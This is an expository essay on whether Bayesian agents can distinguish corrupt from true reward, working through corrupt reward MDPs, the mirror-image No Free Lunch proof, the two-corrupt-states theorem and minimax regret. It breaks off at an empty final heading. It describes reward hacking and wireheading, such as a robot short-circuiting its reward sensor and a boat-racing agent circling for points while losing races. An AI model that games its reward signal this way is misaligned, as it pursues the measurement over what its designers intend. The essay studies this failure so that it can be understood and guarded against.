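# Can a Bayesian agent tell corrupt reward from true reward? Impossibility results, possibility results and the role of the prior

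## True reward, observed reward and what a Bayesian agent does with them

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by giving it a number, the reward, after each step. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. The reward comes from a sensor, a program that scores the agent's behaviour, or a human supervisor. Sensors break, programs contain bugs, and supervisors make mistakes, so the reward the agent receives can differ from the one its designers intended.

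*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. A robot that simply collects observed reward will stay in the shower. A Bayesian robot starts with probabilities for the various ways the sensor could fail and updates them by Bayes' rule as readings come in. It may still be unable to work out that the shower reading is worthless, because the shower might really be where the designers want it, and a working sensor would then give the same reading as the broken one.

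### The corrupt reward MDP

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states (the robot is in the kitchen, the robot is in the shower), a finite set of actions, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything the agent has seen so far, possibly with some randomness.

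Everitt and colleagues put a second reward into this model. In a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which is the reward the designers intend, and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns the true reward into the number the agent receives:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The agent sees only the observed reward $\hat R$, not the true reward $\dot R$. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, $C_s$ is the identity function, so the two rewards are equal. In the shower, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1. If the true reward is 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, the robot observes 0.8 and 1.

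A state is corrupt when its corruption function is not the identity, so the observed reward in a corrupt state can still equal the true reward by chance. For example, if the true reward in the shower happened to be 1, the short-circuited sensor would be correct, but the agent would have no reason to rely on it.

The definition does not depend on what causes the corruption. The same model covers an agent that hijacks its own reward channel ("wireheading") and a boat-racing agent that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016, which circled a small lagoon hitting the same targets while losing every race. The model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in a given state never changes. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and changing corruption among their open questions.

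Corruption is a harder problem than noise because averaging doesn't remove it. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses a common model of noise, in which the observed reward is the mean reward plus a random error with mean zero, so the errors tend to cancel over many readings. If the kitchen sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.02, and the average of 10,000 readings by 0.002. In the shower, 10,000 readings average exactly 1, and if the true reward there is 0, that average is off by the whole width of the scale. In the basic CRMDP, the observed reward is a fixed function of the state, so a second visit to the shower repeats the first reading, and an agent that has visited every state once can get no more reward data.

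### Prior, posterior and two agents

A Bayesian agent does not know which CRMDP it is in. It has a class $\mathcal M$ of environments that it considers possible, and a prior $b$, which assigns a probability $b(\mu)$ to each environment $\mu$ in the class. As it acts, it accumulates an observed history $h$ of states, actions and observed rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the agent's probabilities in the light of that history:

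$$b(\mu \mid h) = \frac{b(\mu)\,P_\mu(h)}{\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal M} b(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}.$$

Here $P_\mu(h)$ is the probability of the history when the agent follows its policy in $\mu$. The update shifts probability toward environments in which the history was more likely. An environment with prior probability 0 stays at 0 after any history, so Everitt and colleagues assume that the prior has full support, meaning $b(\mu) > 0$ for every environment in the class.

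Suppose a robot considers three environments possible. In all three, the kitchen's true reward is 0.8, the sensor works there, and the robot can stay where it is or move to the other room in one step. The environments differ only in the shower, where the robot starts and gets a first reading of 1.

| Environment | True reward in shower | Observed reward in shower | Prior | Posterior after a reading of 1 |
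|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good shower | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Short circuit | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Bad shower, working sensor | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

What the robot does next depends on what it maximises. Write $\hat G_t(\mu, \pi)$ for the total observed reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ up to time $t$, and $\dot G_t(\mu, \pi)$ for the total true reward. Everitt and colleagues define two agents:

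- The RL agent picks the policy with the greatest $\sum_\mu b(\mu)\,\hat G_t(\mu, \pi)$, the expected observed reward.
- The CR agent (for "corrupt reward") picks the policy with the greatest $\sum_\mu b(\mu)\,\dot G_t(\mu, \pi)$, the expected true reward.

In the example, the RL agent compares the shower's observed reward of 1 with the kitchen's 0.8 and stays in the shower. The CR agent computes the shower's expected true reward, $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$. This is less than 0.8, so it leaves for the kitchen.

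The CR agent uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, so it gains nothing by raising the observed reward. Over a long horizon, both agents will typically explore first and then exploit what they have learned, but a CR agent that has come to regard a high observed reward as probably corrupt will avoid that state, while the RL agent will seek it out. This makes it reasonable to hope that the CR agent is safe, but Everitt and colleagues prove that it fails when any corruption is possible and can fail even when at most two states are corrupt.

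Both agents are idealisations, since computing their policies exactly is infeasible in most practical settings, but they have practical counterparts. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, converges to the RL agent's behaviour in simple settings. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward function from what a human does, is an attempt to build something like the CR agent.

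### Regret

To say how badly an agent does, one needs a standard of comparison. Regret compares the agent with a policy that knows the environment from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu, \pi') - \dot G_t(\mu, \pi).$$

Both terms count true reward, even when the agent was maximising observed reward. Worst-case regret over a class is the largest regret in any environment in that class. Prior-averaged regret is $\sum_\mu b(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t)$, which weights the regret in each environment by the agent's prior probability for that environment.

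In the example, the CR agent that moves to the kitchen loses nothing if the sensor has short-circuited, but loses 0.2 at every step if the shower is good. The RL agent loses nothing if the shower is good, but loses 0.8 at every step if the sensor has short-circuited. If the shower is bad and the sensor works, both agents read 0 and go to the kitchen. After $t$ steps, the worst-case regret is $0.2t$ for the CR agent and $0.8t$ for the RL agent. Averaged over the prior, the regret is $0.1 \times 0.2t = 0.02t$ for the CR agent and $0.3 \times 0.8t = 0.24t$ for the RL agent.

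Time-averaged regret, which is regret divided by $t$, is the useful measure over a long run. If it goes to 0 as $t$ grows, regret is sublinear. The agent may make mistakes early on, but mistakes become a vanishing share of what it does. If time-averaged regret settles at a positive number, regret is linear and the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does time-averaged regret, and a value near 1 means that the agent gets almost none of the reward while an informed policy gets almost all of it. Both agents in the example have linear regret, but at very different rates.

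The CR agent minimises prior-averaged regret by construction. The informed policy's reward does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising expected true reward is equivalent to minimising prior-averaged regret. This does not guarantee low worst-case regret. Suppose the robot's prior gives less probability to the short circuit: 0.36 for the good shower, 0.04 for the short circuit, and 0.6 for the bad shower as before. After a reading of 1, the good shower has posterior probability 0.9. The expected true reward in the shower is now 0.9, which is higher than the kitchen's 0.8, so the CR agent stays in the shower. Its prior-averaged regret is $0.04 \times 0.8t = 0.032t$, less than half of the $0.072t$ it would incur in the kitchen. Its worst-case regret is $0.8t$, the same as the RL agent's.

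Regret is never negative, so $b(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t)$ is at most the prior-averaged regret. The regret in any one environment is therefore at most the prior-averaged regret divided by that environment's prior probability (here $0.032t / 0.04 = 0.8t$). If the prior is fixed and has full support, sublinear prior-averaged regret implies sublinear regret in every environment. If the prior-averaged regret is linear, it can be small even when the loss is very large in an environment with low prior probability.

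### Odds that never move

The table above contains a detail on which everything else rests. Before the reading, the short circuit was three times as probable as the good shower (0.3 against 0.1). After the reading it is still three times as probable (0.75 against 0.25), and no further reading will change this. To see why, divide Bayes' rule for one environment $\mu$ by Bayes' rule for another, $\mu'$. The denominators cancel:

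$$\frac{b(\mu \mid h)}{b(\mu' \mid h)} = \frac{b(\mu)}{b(\mu')} \cdot \frac{P_\mu(h)}{P_{\mu'}(h)}.$$

The two environments are indistinguishable if they give the same probability to every observed history under every policy. The last factor is then 1 for any history that is possible in them, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many steps the agent takes.

Two CRMDPs are indistinguishable whenever they share a transition function and an observed reward function. The probability of an observed history is a product over its steps, and each step contributes

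- the probability that the policy picks that action,
- the transition probability,
- a 1 or a 0, according to whether the environment shows that observed reward in that state.

The policy depends only on the observed history, so it contributes the same factor to the product in both environments. The true reward does not appear in the product. This argument holds for every policy, so no exploration strategy helps.

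Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of data. They note that data can shift belief between groups of equivalent values but never revise the prior within a group. The robot still learns something about true reward. Its probability that the shower is worth 1 rose from 0.1 to 0.25, entirely because it ruled out the possibility of a bad shower with a working sensor. The relative probability of a good shower and a short circuit did not change from the prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, discusses the same limitation under the slogan "there is no Bayesian free lunch".

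Everitt and colleagues attribute the CR agent's failures to insufficient data, which can mean either too few observations or observations of the wrong kind. Suppose the robot also starts with even odds on whether the kitchen door sticks on 10% or 30% of attempts. If the door sticks once in five attempts, the odds barely move (about 0.9 to 1 for the 10% hypothesis). If it sticks five times in fifty, they reach about 336 to 1, so the robot only needed more observations. With the shower, the observations are of the wrong kind, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many the robot makes.

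Economists make the same distinction between statistical problems, which a larger sample reduces, and identification problems, which would remain with a sample of unlimited size. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) explains that a larger sample sharpens the inferences one can already make but does not allow new kinds of inference. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) connects identification problems with the old philosophical worry that several theories may fit all the evidence equally well. The worry also arises when sensors work properly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies feedback, such as human demonstrations, that several reward functions explain equally well.

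Manski argues that new kinds of inference require either new knowledge about the thing under study or a new process that yields different data. For a Bayesian agent, new knowledge means a smaller class or a different prior. If the designers can guarantee that the shower sensor works, the class no longer includes the short circuit, and the agent can conclude from a reading of 1 that the true reward is also 1.

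*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point, and a scorekeeper who reports each result. After four rounds the reports flip. Either the buttons swapped, or the scorekeeper began to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, so more reports cannot distinguish them. Nik Khah, who built the game to test language models, then adds a different kind of data, one independently verified result from a later round. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every round from then on. The verified result therefore matches the report with probability 1 if the buttons swapped and probability 0 if the scorekeeper is lying, so a single check takes a Bayesian agent from its prior odds to certainty.

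## When any corruption is possible

Suppose any room might have any true reward, any sensor might turn any true reward into any reading, and the robot has no independently verified result to compare its readings with. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy then does badly in at least one of the environments the designers can't rule out. They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorems for optimisation.

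For the exact statement, let rewards take values in a finite, evenly spaced set that runs from 0 to 1, such as {0, 0.5, 1}. Let the class $\mathcal M$ contain every true reward function with values in this set, combined with every corruption function. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every number of steps $t$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi, t),$$

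where $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, t)$ is the worst-case regret of $\pi$ over the class. The policy $\check\pi$ that reaches the maximum on the right is as bad as a policy can be, and no other policy can get its worst-case regret below half of that.

The theorem's bound is relative to the worst policy because the transition function limits how much regret any policy can have. If the robot can choose its room freely at every step, the worst policy has regret $t$ and the bound is $t/2$. If a locked door keeps the robot in one room, no policy has any regret and the bound is 0.

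### The mirror-image proof

The proof gives every environment a partner that looks the same to the agent and has the opposite true rewards.

1. Take any environment $\mu$ with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption function $C$. Its mirror image $\mu^-$ has the same transition function, with $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$ and $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. Because the rewards are evenly spaced, $1 - r$ is a possible reward whenever $r$ is. The class contains all functions, so it contains the mirror image too.
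2. The observed rewards are the same in both environments, since $C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. The two environments are therefore indistinguishable, and any policy visits the same states with the same probabilities in both.
3. Each visit to a state $s$ is worth $\dot R(s)$ in $\mu$ and $1 - \dot R(s)$ in $\mu^-$. Over $t$ steps the two true returns add up to a constant: $\dot G_t(\mu, \pi) + \dot G_t(\mu^-, \pi) = t$.
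4. The best policy in the mirror image is therefore the worst policy in the original. If $M_\mu$ and $m_\mu$ are the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can get in $\mu$, the highest in $\mu^-$ is $t - m_\mu$.
5. Now add the regrets of $\pi$ in the two environments:

$$\big(M_\mu - \dot G_t(\mu, \pi)\big) + \big(t - m_\mu - \dot G_t(\mu^-, \pi)\big) = M_\mu - m_\mu.$$

6. The policy $\pi$ has dropped out of the right-hand side. The larger of two numbers is at least their mean, so $\pi$ has a regret of at least $(M_\mu - m_\mu)/2$ in one of the two environments. The difference $M_\mu - m_\mu$ is the regret of the worst policy in $\mu$. Choosing the $\mu$ for which it is greatest gives the theorem.

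The argument doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it covers Bayesian agents, agents with unlimited computing power and agents that explore for a million steps first.

### Two rooms, two rewards

Suppose a house has a shower and a kitchen, the robot can go to either room at every step, and rewards are 0 or 1. Each room's sensor can work correctly, invert the reward, be stuck at 0, or be stuck at 1. There are four true reward functions and $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of sensor behaviors, which makes 64 environments.

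Suppose the robot reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Sixteen environments fit these readings, and each of the four possible true reward functions occurs in four of them. The readings therefore rule out the other 48 environments but none of the true reward functions.

In one of the sixteen, both sensors work, so the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. In its mirror image both sensors invert, so the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. Over $t$ steps, some simple policies do as follows in this pair:

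| Policy | Regret if both sensors work | Regret if both invert | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shower | 0 | $t$ | $t$ |
| Always the kitchen | $t$ | 0 | $t$ |
| Shower three quarters of the time | $0.25t$ | $0.75t$ | $0.75t$ |
| A coin flip at every step | $0.5t$ | $0.5t$ | $0.5t$ |

The regrets in each row add up to $t$, as step 5 requires, so a policy can lower its regret in one environment only by raising it in the other. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a robot. A robot that stays in the shower does badly if the shower reward is corrupt, and one that leaves to bake cakes does badly if the cake reward is corrupt.

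### Can an agent beat a random one?

The coin flip attains the bound over all 64 environments. Its expected reward per step is the average of the two rooms' true rewards, while an informed policy gets the larger of the two, which is at most one half more. Randomness isn't essential, because a robot that alternates between the rooms does equally well over an even number of steps.

In their conclusions, Everitt and colleagues say the theorem shows that, without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". This is correct for worst-case regret in the two-room house, but in general it depends on what the random agent randomises over. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticise common forms of random exploration with an example in which one action leads to one state and many actions all lead to another. Suppose the robot has ten actions, one leading to the kitchen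 and nine to the shower. An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random spends 90% of its time in the shower, and loses $0.9t$ if only the kitchen is worth anything. An agent that flips a coin between the rooms never loses more than $0.5t$, so it outperforms the agent that picks actions at random.

The gloss holds when every action leads to a different room, but with more than two rooms, the best policy improves on the worst by less than a factor of 2. With $n$ rooms, every policy spends at most $1/n$ of its time in at least one of them. The readings are compatible with every true reward function, including the one in which that room is worth 1 and all the others 0. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least $(1 - 1/n)t$, and picking rooms uniformly at random attains this bound. The best possible worst-case regret is $0.5t$ with two rooms and $0.9t$ with ten, against $t$ for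 the worst policy.

The gloss also holds on average, not just in the worst case. By step 3, every policy has an average true return of $t/2$ over an environment and its mirror image, so all agents do equally well by this measure, including one designed to do as badly as possible.

### What a Bayesian agent believes here

A Bayesian agent averages over environments in this way, using its prior as the weights. Suppose the prior gives each environment the same probability as its mirror image. A state worth $r$ in one is worth $1 - r$ in the other, so its expected true reward is 1/2. Because the two environments are indistinguishable, no reading can change the odds between them, and the expected true reward of every state stays at 1/2 after any history.

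The CR agent, which maximises expected true reward, is then indifferent between all policies, so its tie-breaking rule determines what it does. Its worst-case regret could be $t/2$ if it flips coins, or $t$ if it settles in the first room on an alphabetical list. The RL agent instead goes to the room with the highest reading, and its worst-case regret is $t$.

Equal weight within each pair is a weaker condition than a uniform prior. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on a true reward of 0 or 1 in each room and treats the rooms and their sensors as independent. It then learns nothing about the true reward from a sensor's reading exactly when the sensor is as likely to invert as to work. For example, if the probabilities are 40% for working, 40% for inverting and 10% for each way of being stuck, a reading of 1 leaves the expected true reward at 0.5.

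Suppose the prior is slightly uneven, with 26% on working, 24% on inverting and 25% on each way of being stuck. If the true reward is 1, the robot reads 1 with probability $0.26 + 0.25 = 0.51$. If the true reward is 0, it reads 1 with probability $0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49$. The robot therefore expects a true reward of 0.51 after reading 1 and 0.49 after reading 0. A CR agent that starts in the kitchen and reads 0 there moves to the shower, reads 1, and stays forever.

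If we swap the 26% and the 24%, the same reading of 0 gives the kitchen an expected value of 0.51. The agent then never leaves the kitchen, because no reading in the shower could give the shower a higher expected value. Two robots in the same house settle permanently in different rooms because their priors differ by two percentage points.

Readings help determine which room the robot prefers, but the prior alone determines whether a reading of 1 counts for or against a room, and no reading can test that part of the prior. The robot in the shower has a worst-case regret of $t$, which it incurs if the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. Its own posterior gives this case a probability of about 24% ($0.49 \times 0.49$).

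A lopsided prior can still be reasonable. An engineer who knows that manufacturers rarely wire sensors backwards might put 95% on the sensor working, 1% on it inverting the reward and 2% on each way it could be stuck. A reading of 1 would then raise the expected true reward to 0.97. The engineer's knowledge of sensors would have to justify those percentages, because the robot would reach the same 0.97 from that reading in a house where every sensor was inverted.

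### Is the class too wide to matter?

The proof relies on houses in which every sensor reports the exact opposite of the truth. No one expects to find such a house, so one could fairly object that the theorem has little bearing on real robots.

Everitt and colleagues concede most of this. They call the result unsurprising, because observed and true reward have effectively no connection when the class contains every corruption function. They take the theorem as a reason to make a precise assumption about how the two are related, and then ask what an agent can do under it. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats the theorem the same way, noting that CRMDPs are unlearnable in general but that further assumptions can pick out subclasses an agent can learn.

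The proof also gives some guidance on which assumptions would help. Mirroring turns a working sensor into an inverting one, so every uncorrupted state in the original is corrupt in the mirror image. If fewer than half of the states can be corrupt, every environment in the class has a mirror image outside it, and the proof no longer works.

Another option is to assume that observed reward is always within some small $\varepsilon$ of true reward. An agent that trusted its readings would then lose at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because their own examples, including the short-circuited shower, violate it.

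The objection has less force against ordinary faults, since a short circuit is enough to make the shower's reading worthless.

### Nayebi's "no free lunch"

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the same name for a result based on a different argument. Nayebi treats alignment as a communication problem in which $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different priors, and they reach agreement when any two of them differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the value they expect on each task, with probability above $1 - \delta$.

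In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) proves that for some objectives and priors, any protocol needs on the order of $M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. This bound grows linearly with the number of tasks, $M$, and quadratically with the number of agents, $N$. The proof counts bits and uses no mirror images. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people will have to agree on a short list.

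The bound concerns the resources needed for agreement, and agents that have them succeed. Nayebi also proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power reach agreement after at most on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages. In the two-room house, by contrast, no number of readings gets worst-case regret below $t/2$.

Nayebi's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces is also mainly about the resources agents need. It rests chiefly on a proposition about agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' priors differ so slightly that the agents need on the order of $e^D$ samples, which is about 485 million for $D = 20$. The proposition doesn't involve an agent that maximises a reward, so "reward hacking" is Nayebi's interpretation of what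 happens when rare, harmful states go unsampled. More samples would help these agents, whereas the robot's problem is that its observations are of the wrong kind.

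## When at most two states are corrupt

The mirror-image proof doesn't cover a class of large environments in which at most two states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the RL agent and the CR agent can still lose almost all the available reward in such a class, even if high rewards are common and the agent can move freely between states.

### Safe states and easy environments

The first assumption limits how many states can be corrupt. The designers know a set of safe states, $\mathcal S^{\text{safe}}$, none of which is corrupt. A safe state might be one in which the robot is back in the lab, where engineers have checked the sensor. All other states are risky, and at most $q$ of them are corrupt. In symbols, $C_s$ is the identity function for every safe state and for at least $|\mathcal S^{\text{risky}}| - q$ of the risky ones. The agent knows $q$ and which states are safe,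 but not which risky states are corrupt. Setting $q = 0$ rules out corruption, and if there are no safe states and $q$ equals the number of states, the assumption allows any corruption.

The second assumption makes the environment easy. Write $n$ for the number of risky states. An environment is easy if

- the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time,
- every state has an action that keeps the agent there,
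- for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most $\delta n$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$.

The last condition requires that, when the risky states are ordered from lowest true reward to highest, the first has a true reward of at least $1/n$, the second at least $2/n$, and so on up to the last, whose true reward must be 1. At least half of the risky states therefore have a true reward of at least 1/2.

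Without this condition, a house could have only one valuable room, whose broken sensor reads 0 like the sensors in every other room. No agent could find that room except by luck, so we would learn little about Bayesian reasoning from an agent's failure to find it. The condition doesn't cover the safe states, because if they had high rewards too, the robot could stay in the lab.

Everitt and colleagues admit that an agent can seldom stay in a state at will, except in toy problems and in bandit problems, where the agent picks from the same fixed set of options at every step. They include this condition partly because showing that an agent fails even under favourable circumstances is a stronger result.

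### The theorem

For any $n \ge q > 1$, there is a class $\mathcal M$ that meets both assumptions and in which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi^{\mathrm{RL}},t)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi^{\mathrm{CR}},t)=1-\frac1n.$$

For the CR agent, the theorem also requires a prior under which some set of readings gives one state a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others.

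No policy in this class can do worse, because every risky state is worth between $1/n$ and 1, so an agent choosing among them can lose at most $1 - 1/n$ per step. This maximum is 0.67 with three risky states and 0.99 with a hundred. The conference version by Everitt and colleagues uses the total number of states in place of $n$, which gives the same value if there are no safe states. The proof in their longer version uses the number of risky states.

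The theorem shows that such a class exists, not that every class with two corrupt states is like this. A designer who knows more about the sensors may have a smaller class in which the CR agent does well.

### How the proof works

The proof uses pairs of indistinguishable environments, as the mirror-image proof does, but it changes the true rewards of only two states.

1. Take $n$ risky rooms and give the robot one action per room, which takes it there from anywhere. The possible rewards are $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. The class contains environments in which at most two rooms are corrupt and the true rewards meet the high-reward condition. The readings must meet that condition too, and one room must read $1/n$.
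2. Let the CR agent explore every room, and suppose that its readings leave it with a single preferred room, $s^*$. It then stays in $s^*$.
3. The agent behaves in the same way in every other environment that produces these readings. It remains to find one in which $s^*$ is worth $1/n$ and another room is worth 1.
4. Suppose $s^*$ reads more than $1/n$. Let $s'$ be the room that reads $1/n$. Set the true reward of $s^*$ to $1/n$ and that of $s'$ to 1, and let every other sensor work. Only two rooms are corrupt. The true rewards are the readings with $s^*$ and $s'$ swapped and $s'$ then raised to 1, so they still meet the high-reward condition.
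5. Suppose instead that $s^*$ reads $1/n$. Let every sensor work. The readings meet the high-reward condition, so some other room reads 1 and is worth 1, while the agent sits in a room worth $1/n$.

In both cases the agent loses $1 - 1/n$ at every step once it has settled. A class with at most two corrupt rooms also meets the first assumption for any larger $q$, so the proof covers every $q > 1$.

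For the RL agent, Everitt and colleagues also require that only one room shows a reward of 1. Whatever its prior, the agent settles in that room, which is nearly worthless in the environment from step 4.

Step 5 deals with an agent that prefers low readings. Some priors produce this seemingly perverse preference, and the agent then fails even in a house with no broken sensors. Everitt and colleagues explain that a CR agent typically comes to prefer the observed reward value that its prior most closely associates with high true reward. A room can show that value, whatever it is, and still have almost no true reward.

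Step 2 assumes that the agent has explored every room. A real CR agent might skip a room if no reading there could change its choice of room, but it would still settle in $s^*$. If it settled elsewhere when a full tour would have shown $s^*$ to have a strictly higher expected true reward, it would lose expected true reward at every later step just to avoid a tour of at most $n$ steps. An agent that maximises expected true reward over a long enough horizon would not do this.

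### Three rooms

The arithmetic in this illustrative example does not come from Everitt and colleagues. A house has three risky rooms, with possible rewards of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. At most two are corrupt. The robot explores all three and reads 1/3 in room 1, 2/3 in room 2 and 1 in room 3.

With three rooms, the high-reward condition means that at most one room is worth 1/3 and at least one is worth 1. Sixteen true reward functions qualify:

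- one in which all three rooms are worth 1,
- six in which exactly two rooms are worth 1,
- nine in which exactly one room is worth 1.

Five of the sixteen disagree with the readings in every room. They would need three corrupt rooms, so the robot can rule them out. The other eleven are as follows.

| True reward in room 3 | Possible true rewards in rooms 1 and 2 | Number of functions | Loss per step in room 3 |
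|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any combination except 1/3 in both | 8 | 0 |
| 2/3 | (1, 2/3) or (1/3, 1) | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | (1, 2/3) | 1 | 2/3 |

Suppose the robot's prior gives equal weight to every admissible combination of true rewards and readings. After the tour, each of the eleven functions has probability 1/11. The expected true reward is then $8/11 \approx 0.727$ in each of rooms 1 and 2, and $29/33 \approx 0.879$ in room 3. The CR agent stays in room 3, as the RL agent would.

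Giving equal weight to every pair of a true reward function and a corruption function would change the numbers slightly, because some readings can arise from more corruption functions than others. The expected true rewards would be 0.674, 0.729 and 0.913, and the robot would still stay in room 3.

The last row of the table is the environment from step 4. Room 1 has a true reward of 1 and an observed reward of 1/3, while room 3 has a true reward of 1/3 and an observed reward of 1. The robot's regret in this environment is 2/3 per step, which is $1 - 1/n$ for $n = 3$. But the robot assigns these true rewards a posterior probability of only 1/11, and its expected regret per step is $(2 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac23)/11 \approx 0.121$.

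With a different prior, an agent can prefer low readings. Suppose the robot's builder has seen many units in which a wiring fault swaps the readings of rooms 1 and 3. The robot might then give a posterior probability of 70% to the true rewards (1, 2/3, 1/3) and 3% to each of the other ten functions. The expected true rewards of rooms 1, 2 and 3 become 0.91, 0.69 and 0.51. The robot therefore settles in room 1, which has the lowest reading. If all three sensors work, it gets 2/3 less reward at every step than it would in room 3.

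### One corrupt room instead of two

If at most one room can be corrupt, the same readings are enough to solve the problem. Suppose room 3 were worth less than its reading of 1. The other two sensors would then have to be right, so rooms 1 and 2 would be worth 1/3 and 2/3, and no room would be worth 1. That would violate the high-reward condition, so room 3 must be worth 1. The robot loses nothing by going there, under any prior that satisfies the two assumptions.

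The argument fails when two rooms are corrupt. A false high reading in one room requires a false low reading in the room that is really worth 1, and a second broken sensor can produce it.

The argument for $q = 1$ depends on room 3 being the only room with a reading of 1. Suppose the readings were 2/3, 1 and 1 instead. The true rewards could be (2/3, 1/3, 1) or (2/3, 1, 1/3), each with one wrong reading, so a robot that settled in room 2 or room 3 could lose 2/3 per step. A robot that settled in room 1 could lose just as much, since the true rewards could also be (1/3, 1, 1). In a class made up of environments with these readings, a CR agent with a strict preference for any room therefore fails with just one corrupt room, even though this particular proof requires $q > 1$.

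### In what sense does the CR agent fail?

Everitt and colleagues describe both agents as failing. That description can sound odd for the CR agent, because by construction no other policy has a lower prior-averaged regret. In the three-room house, staying in room 3 gives an average regret of 0.121 per step, compared with 0.273 for staying in room 1 or room 2. A robot that relies on its prior and aims to minimize average regret has no reason to behave differently.

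The theorem shows that the CR agent never solves the problem, because even its average regret grows linearly, by 0.121 per step.

The three-room house also shows how the average and the worst case can favour different policies. Here are the regrets per step after the tour, with equal weights on the eleven functions:

| Policy | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 3 | 0.121 | 0.667 |
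| Stay in room 1 or room 2 | 0.273 | 0.667 |
| Visit the three rooms in turn | 0.222 | 0.333 |

Staying in any one room has a worst-case regret of 2/3, and the CR agent chose the room with the lowest average regret. Visiting the rooms in turn halves the worst-case regret but nearly doubles the average regret. The worst case improves because the true rewards of the three rooms always add up to at least 2.

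*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves that a policy's worst-case regret equals its average regret under whichever prior is worst for that policy. That prior can put all its probability on a single environment. A critic who judges the CR agent by its worst case therefore replaces the agent's prior with one that assigns probability 1 to the two sensors having failed.

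The critic chooses the prior after seeing the policy, which may seem unfair. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider a game in which an agent picks a policy and nature picks a prior, and neither sees the other's choice. For a finite set of environments, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the best policy's average regret under the least favourable prior. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives the same equality for bandit problems that change over time. Both results rely on von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

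In the three-room house, the least favourable prior leaves two equally likely explanations of the readings. Either all three sensors work, or the readings for rooms 1 and 3 are swapped. Every room then has an expected true reward of 2/3, and every policy loses 1/3 per step on average. Visiting the rooms in turn never loses more than that, so 1/3 is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee after the tour.

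Giving the CR agent this pessimistic prior wouldn't be enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that every prior has a best policy that never randomises, but that such a policy may be best only against that prior. Under the even-odds prior, the CR agent is indifferent between all three rooms, so staying in room 3 forever is one of its best policies. The worst-case regret of that policy is still 2/3.

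In their experiments, policies trained against approximately worst-case priors were more robust than policies trained on a uniform prior. Their theory assumes the agent knows the reward function but is uncertain about the transitions, so it supports planning against bad priors in general but doesn't show what happens when rewards are corrupt.

### When is the worst case the right test?

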